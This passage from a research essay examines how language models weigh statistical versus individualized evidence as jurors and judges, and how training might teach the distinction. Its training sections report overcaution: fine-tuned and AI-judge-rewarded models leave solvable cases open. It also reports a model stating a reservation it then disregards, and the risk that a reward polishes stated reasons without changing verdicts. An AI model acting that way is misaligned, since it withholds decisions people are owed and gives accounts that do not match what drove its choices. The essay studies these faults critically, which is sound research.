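These ratings are estimates of probability, not verdicts, so they cannot show whether there is a verdict gap, but they do affect how one should test for it. If the flight share always appeared on the last page of the greenhouse file and the witness always on the first, a model might seem to favour statistics only because they came later. The results also matter for how courts use an assistant. If a clerk asked GPT-4o for a provisional view of guilt when the police file arrived and a final one after the defence had replied, the first request alone would probably make the final answer somewhat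 less favourable to the defendant.

### Jurors with politics

Newer models change their verdicts depending on the kind of juror they are told to be, even when the evidence stays the same. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, Wu (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test, JuryBench, contains 500 disputed criminal cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who does not. The models played 12 jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. They made 432,000 decisions in all, choosing between acquittal and a list of charges, with and without hearing a statement from the defendant. A human expert had rated the severity of the charges from 0 to 15.

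In most models, between 70 and 80 per cent of decisions stayed the same after the defendant's statement. When the statement had an effect, it often hurt the defendant, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. The average change was small, ranging from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3. Some simulated jurors treated an expression of remorse as an admission. This can be legitimate when the defendant apologises for the act itself, since that may show who did it, but not when the defendant only expresses regret that somebody died.

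The match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background mattered more consistently than the emotional force of the statement or the remorse in it. With nearly every model, jurors were more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their own politics, and conservative jurors were harsher overall. A group trait therefore changed verdicts, but the effect looks more like sympathy than an unstated base rate. If jurors believed that people of some background commit more crime, such a defendant should seem more guilty to all of them. In JuryBench, the same background helped a defendant with some jurors and hurt with others.

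The test's design may also explain part of the effect. GPT-5.4 wrote the defendants and the jurors and scored which political side would feel more sympathy for each defendant, and a trained sociologist checked the scores. The models were then instructed to play those jurors. A model that played a partisan juror convincingly would show the effect even if it would ignore politics when advising a judge.

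JuryBench cannot show whether the verdicts rested on the evidence that the jurors mentioned. Wu asked the models to check each verdict against their stated reasons and to decide again if the two did not fit. This makes the data more consistent, but it removes the cases in which something other than the stated evidence might have influenced the verdict. Wu also did not ask the models for probabilities, so the data cannot show whether a statement changed what a juror believed or only what the juror was willing to forgive.

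### Following the rule, if there is one

Language models, which have no political role to play, tend to follow legal rules more strictly than human judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 U.S. federal judges. The judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, in which the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges and precedent did not, while GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They called it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the rules and disregards other considerations.

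In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner described a second experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner considered the models' consistency a possible weakness, since good judges sometimes have reason to depart from a rule, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

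A larger study suggests that the models' formalism depends on their instructions. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the law, while people balanced the two. Asking a model to predict what a judge would decide, instead of deciding itself, made it somewhat less rigid. Supplying precedents made little difference, whereas precedent had a strong effect in Posner and Saran's experiment. Perhaps a precedent adds little when the prompt already contains a clear rule, but the two studies also used different cases.

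Formalism could help a model apply the distinction between statistical and individualized evidence. A formalist model would not hold Blue Bus liable out of pity for an injured driver, and if it had learned that the law forbids a finding based on a base rate alone, it would probably apply that rule every time. But it would also have to recognize that this case falls under the rule. Both steps are harder here than in a dispute over which jurisdiction's law applies. Courts have never put their reluctance to rely on statistics alone into a single rule, and the case file will not identify which element of the claim rests only on statistics.

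The firearm experiment suggests that models may not bring up relevant knowledge unprompted. Pompedda and colleagues asked GPT-4o 90 true-or-false questions about the 2016 report, and it got 55.6 per cent right, which is no better than guessing. When given the report, it got 93.3 per cent right, and as a juror it almost stopped convicting. GPT-4o is now old, and a newer model may well know the report, but knowing about a criticism does not guarantee that a model will apply it to a case that does not mention it.

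Formalism could also lead a model to the wrong verdict. A civil court would most likely give it the rule that a claim must be "more likely than not" true. If the model takes those words literally, 80 per cent is enough, and it will find Blue Bus liable. The result might also depend on whether the model treats the objection to statistical verdicts as a matter of law or as one of fairness, which is how some of Arkes's jurors apparently saw it. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that a model might set the objection aside if told to follow the law but accept it if told to be fair.

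Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. Some human judges would refuse to rely on the fleet share and others might accept it, and an appeal court could compare their reasons. A model that misread the civil standard would probably do so in nearly every case that depended on a base rate. The obvious remedy would be to state the rule in the prompt, but a model that applied it as rigidly as these did might then reject the DNA match in *Nelson* or dismiss the daughters' claims in *Sindell*.

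## How could training make a model respect the distinction?

A model that calculates correctly and follows rules still has to learn that a high probability may not be enough for a finding. Courts and developers could try to teach this with written rules, worked examples or rewards. They could also withhold certain information from the model. Researchers have tried all of these methods on related problems, but apparently never on matched statistical and individualized evidence.

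### What the model should learn

Estimating the probability is likely the easiest part, since current models make few mistakes when the prompt gives the numbers. In Jhang's later experiments, models came close to the smallest possible error when they worked through the calculation in a few short steps. Asking them to weight several candidate estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. A court may therefore only need to ask for a short calculation.

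The model should also report what evidence the probability is based on. An estimate of 0.8 based entirely on a company's share of the buses means something different to a judge than one based on a witness's testimony.

It then has to apply the burden of proof, which decides who loses when a fact is unproven. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge cannot leave a case undecided because the evidence is unclear. They want AI systems to be able to report a fact as "unproven" and then apply the burden-of-proof rules of the relevant legal system. In the bus case, a model should report that nobody has proved whose bus it was, and then find for Blue Bus because the driver had the burden of proof.

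Linna and Linna discuss calculating a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to its own words, and treating a fact as unproven when that confidence is low. They warn that models are often overconfident and that the technique works less well for long answers. Because the technique applies the threshold view to the model's confidence, it would not prevent convictions based on statistics alone even if that confidence were accurate. The model would be 99 per cent confident that Jones attacked the guard, so the technique would let it convict him.

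Finally, the model has to recognize where the law accepts statistics, as in *Tyson Foods* and *Sindell*.

### Written rules

The simplest method is to state the rule. A court can put it in the prompt, and a developer can put it in a published document and train the model to follow that document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and states that the document plays a crucial role in training. In an earlier form of this method, a model used a principle to choose the better of two responses, and training made the preferred kind more likely. One of the principles Anthropic (2023) published favoured the response that most respected "fair treatment, and protection against discrimination".

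OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version forbids hateful content about protected groups, such as races and religions (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, the model should write it without that exclusion, but the advertisement may exclude parents. The rule does not cover a polite memo that treats a man as more likely to be guilty because of the crime rate in his district. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists a broader rule from an earlier version, headed "Uphold fairness". OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

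A general duty of fairness does not decide the bus case, because either side can call losing unfair. Blue Bus would have to pay for an accident that nobody has traced to it, or the injured driver would get nothing. A useful rule would be more specific, and might require the model to report a fact as unproven when the only evidence linking a party to an event is a statistical share, such as Blue Bus's share of the buses, unless the law of that court accepts such proof.

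Models do not always follow specific rules either. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec, and had another model grade the answers. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. The prompts were everyday requests, such as a user asking for three haiku when the model's instructions allowed only one. A rule about base rates is harder to follow because nothing in a case file marks where it applies. Anthropic also warns that Claude's outputs may not always match its constitution.

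### Learning from examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, each of which pairs a task with a good answer. Court decisions with full reasons are an obvious source of such examples. Linna and Linna report that fine-tuning on legal material has led models to cite more relevant statutes, but can make a model worse at other tasks. They add that legal texts cannot help a model decide whether a particular person was in a particular place.

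Published judgments probably also contain few examples of courts drawing the distinction, because lawyers have little reason to bring a case in which a base rate is the only evidence for an essential claim. Training on judgments would therefore expose a model to many convictions on ordinary evidence but very few refusals to rely on a base rate alone, like the one in *Smith v. Rapid Transit*.

Mock jurors' answers are another source of training data. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, found that commercial models predicted jurors' ratings of evidence poorly. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, on about 1,200 human answers. Participants had read one robber's confession and rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely it made them to convict a second defendant, William. The confession had four versions, which named William, called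 him "the other person", left a blank or implicated him indirectly. After fine-tuning, the model's answers to several questions were statistically consistent with people's, though it remained biased for some demographic groups. Harrington and Stillwell had not yet set aside data for testing, and with only four versions, the model may simply have learned the usual answer to each.

Jurors would not be a good standard for a court assistant, even with more data. A model fine-tuned on the verdicts in Wells's experiments would learn the jurors' distrust of the tyre tracks as well as of the traffic share. Data from jurors is better suited to a program that helps a lawyer predict a jury's verdict.

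### Rewarding the decision to leave a case open

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) used this method in *Not Until the Evidence Says So* to teach a model when the evidence is strong enough to state the cause of an accident.

The dataset contains 731 cases, mostly drawn from official reports on aircraft, train and ship accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects, along with some server failures. The model receives a short brief and the titles of the other evidence, and requests items over several turns. It then either closes the case with a conclusion or leaves it open and lists what is missing. For the accident and vehicle cases, the right decision depends on whether the official report determined the cause.

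Bi and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on 545 example investigations by GPT-6 Sol, which had seen the official answers. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The table shows results for 64 test cases. The official reports had determined the cause in 23 of these, and the last two rows cover only those 23. A conclusion is overstated if it presents something as established when the evidence only suggests it.

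| Result | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed the case when the cause was known | 81% | 45% | 81% |
| Left the case open when it was not | 19% | 93% | 85% |
| Overstated its conclusion, according to Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 11% | 20% |
| Overstated its conclusion, according to GPT-6 Sol | 97% | 35% | 38% |
| Made no causal claim, according to Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 40% | 36% |
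| Closed after researchers removed unrelated evidence | 93% | 52% | 77% |
| Closed after they removed the evidence for the conclusion | 87% | 26% | 61% |

Part of the fall in overstatement came from silence, since an answer that names no cause cannot overstate one. On Claude Sonnet 5's figures, the share of overstated conclusions among answers that did make a claim fell from 0.81 / 0.97, or about 84 per cent, to

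0.11 / 0.60 ≈ 18 per cent

after fine-tuning and 0.20 / 0.64, or about 31 per cent, after reinforcement learning. The trained models were therefore more careful even when they named a cause, although they may have done so mainly in the easier cases. Silence was also often correct, because the official reports had left 41 of the 64 causes undetermined. The excessive caution shows up in the first row, where the fine-tuned model closed fewer than half of the cases it should have closed.

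Reinforcement learning corrected most of this. The reward was 1 point for the right decision and −1 for the wrong one, with small deductions for faults such as citing evidence the model had not read, but no direct penalty for overstatement. When Bi and colleagues added a score from an AI judge for the quality of the conclusion, including whether it was overstated, the model closed only 17 per cent of the cases with a known cause. They suspect that when every attempt at a case was wrong, the AI judge still scored some of them higher than others, and that this taught the model to avoid closing cases.

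The success of the simpler reward is partly misleading. Aircraft and vehicle-defect inquiries in the data mostly ended without a cause, while the other official inquiries mostly found one. A rule that decides on base rates alone, by giving the usual outcome for each source, averages 83.0 per cent across the two kinds of case, almost the same as the model's 83.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. The model had learned more than base rates, because it averaged 74 per cent within each source, where the rule scores 50. But it still closed 61 per cent of cases after the researchers had removed the evidence for the conclusion. A court assistant trained in the same way might learn that burglary prosecutions usually end in conviction.

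The choice of training examples also mattered. When trained without examples of open cases, the fine-tuned model never left a case open, and a model trained mainly on convictions could have the same problem. No model was clearly better than chance in any one unfamiliar field, such as medicine or road accidents. The study shows that training can make a model more restrained, but none of its cases tested whether a model treats a base rate differently from witness testimony.

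### Withholding a fact or asking the model to ignore it

A court can reduce the influence of unstated base rates without training the model, by removing the facts that trigger them. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared this with telling a model to ignore race and gender. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B a set of 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and in a blind version that mentioned neither.

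The table shows the average distance between a model's answer and its own blind answer, measured in the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes".

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Estimate your answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted version given later in the conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

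A distance of 3.85 means the odds were about 47 times higher or lower. This may not change the decision if the model is already almost certain, but every instruction moved both models further from their blind answers. The first three instructions reduced the differences between groups somewhat, and the redacted version removed any clear effect of race or gender. However, asking the models to ignore these facts made them more likely to say yes overall. In a criminal court, a similar shift towards one verdict could affect every defendant.

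Christian and Mazor then let each model send a redacted question to a fresh copy of itself. GPT-4.1 used this option 24 per cent of the time when told to ignore race and gender, and a third of its redacted questions still revealed the person's gender through a pronoun. When the models received a copy's answer, they mostly accepted it. A court would do better to have a clerk or a separate program redact the file before the model sees it.

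Redaction has limits in a trial. A deprivation score or a witness's dialect can still suggest a group after the name is removed. Some group traits are also evidence. If a neighbour saw a young man run from the house, the model needs the defendant's age to assess that testimony.

Hiding the fleet share would also be a mistake, because the judge needs the correct probability. The court could instead give a second copy of the model the file without that figure and ask whether anything else connects Blue Bus to the accident. If nothing does, the court knows that the claim depends on the share alone. The same procedure would be wrong for the rarity of a DNA profile, which a court needs to interpret a test on the defendant.

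### A matched pair with a reward

Suppose a lorry knocks down a farmer's wall at night, on a road that only two firms use, Alder and Birch. The farmer sues Alder, and the only dispute is whose lorry it was. In the first version of the case, Alder runs 80 per cent of the lorries on the road. In the second, each firm runs half, and a farmhand who identifies either firm's lorries correctly 80 per cent of the time says the lorry was Alder's.

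The model reads each version in a separate conversation. It fills in the probability that Alder was responsible, the page with any evidence about this particular lorry that points to Alder (or "none"), and a verdict. A program then scores the pair:

R = V + K − |p₁ − 0.8| − |p₂ − 0.8|.

V is 1 if the model finds for Alder in the first version and for the farmer in the second, and 0 otherwise. K is 1 if the model answers "none" in the first version and gives the page with the farmhand's testimony in the second, and 0 otherwise. The two probabilities are p₁ and p₂.

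A model that gets everything right scores 2. One that follows the threshold view can get the probabilities and pages right, but it finds for the farmer both times and scores 1. One that ignores the fleet share and answers 0.5 in the first version can still give the right verdicts, but it loses 0.3 and scores 1.7. A model that always finds for Alder gets no points for its verdicts, because V requires both to be right. The weights are illustrative, and a developer would have to adjust them by experiment.

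A program can check every entry, so the reward does not need the kind of AI judge that made Bi and colleagues' model too cautious. Both versions include the 80 per cent figure, so the model cannot score well by rejecting every percentage. A third version could keep the equal fleets but remove the farmhand. The right probability would then be 0.5, and the model should find for Alder.

### How the training could go wrong

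A model trained only on pairs like this might still learn to reject every claim that rests on population figures, including sound DNA evidence. The training set should therefore include cases like *Nelson*, where the right answer is to convict, and cases like *Tyson Foods*, where an average is acceptable proof. The number of examples matters too. Bi and colleagues' fine-tuned model closed only 7 per cent of the cases with a known cause when trained on a tenth of the examples, 36 per cent with half and 45 per cent with all of them. A model trained on a small set of legal examples might likewise learn to refuse statistical proof before it learns when to accept it.

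A model can also state the right reservation and then disregard it. In one of the accident cases, a small aircraft failed to climb and hit trees. The official report found a partial loss of engine power but could not determine why. Gemini 3.8 Flash also pointed to reduced engine power, and wrote that without maintenance records nobody could determine the precise mechanical reason for the low compression in one cylinder, but it closed the case anyway. A court assistant might similarly write that a criminal record proves nothing and still give it weight. Rewarding the written reasons could make this worse by improving the wording without changing what determines the verdict.

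A better reward would penalize any difference in the probability of guilt that the model assigns to two burglary files that differ only in the defendant's criminal record, in cases where the law forbids using that record to prove guilt. Testers should then vary traits that the training did not cover, such as the defendant's district, because the model may have learned to ignore only criminal records.

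Every reward also depends on someone's view of the right verdict. In the lorry case, rewarding a verdict for Alder on the fleet share means rejecting the threshold view. Rewarding a conviction on a cold hit with no other evidence means accepting Thomson's view over Martin Smith's. If one company trained its model on such verdicts and sold it to courts in many countries, it would in effect have chosen a theory of proof for all those courts.

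Developers could limit this by setting a single right verdict only for cases on which defenders of the courts' reluctance agree, such as Jones's. For disputed cases, they could state a particular court's law in the training file and vary the right verdict with that law. Linna and Linna recommend defining requirements for one area of law at a time, perhaps starting with small consumer claims. Judges in that area could choose the training verdicts and publish them, so that the parties could see which rule the model had learned. A court that preferred the threshold view could use the same lorry case and reward a verdict for the farmer in both versions.
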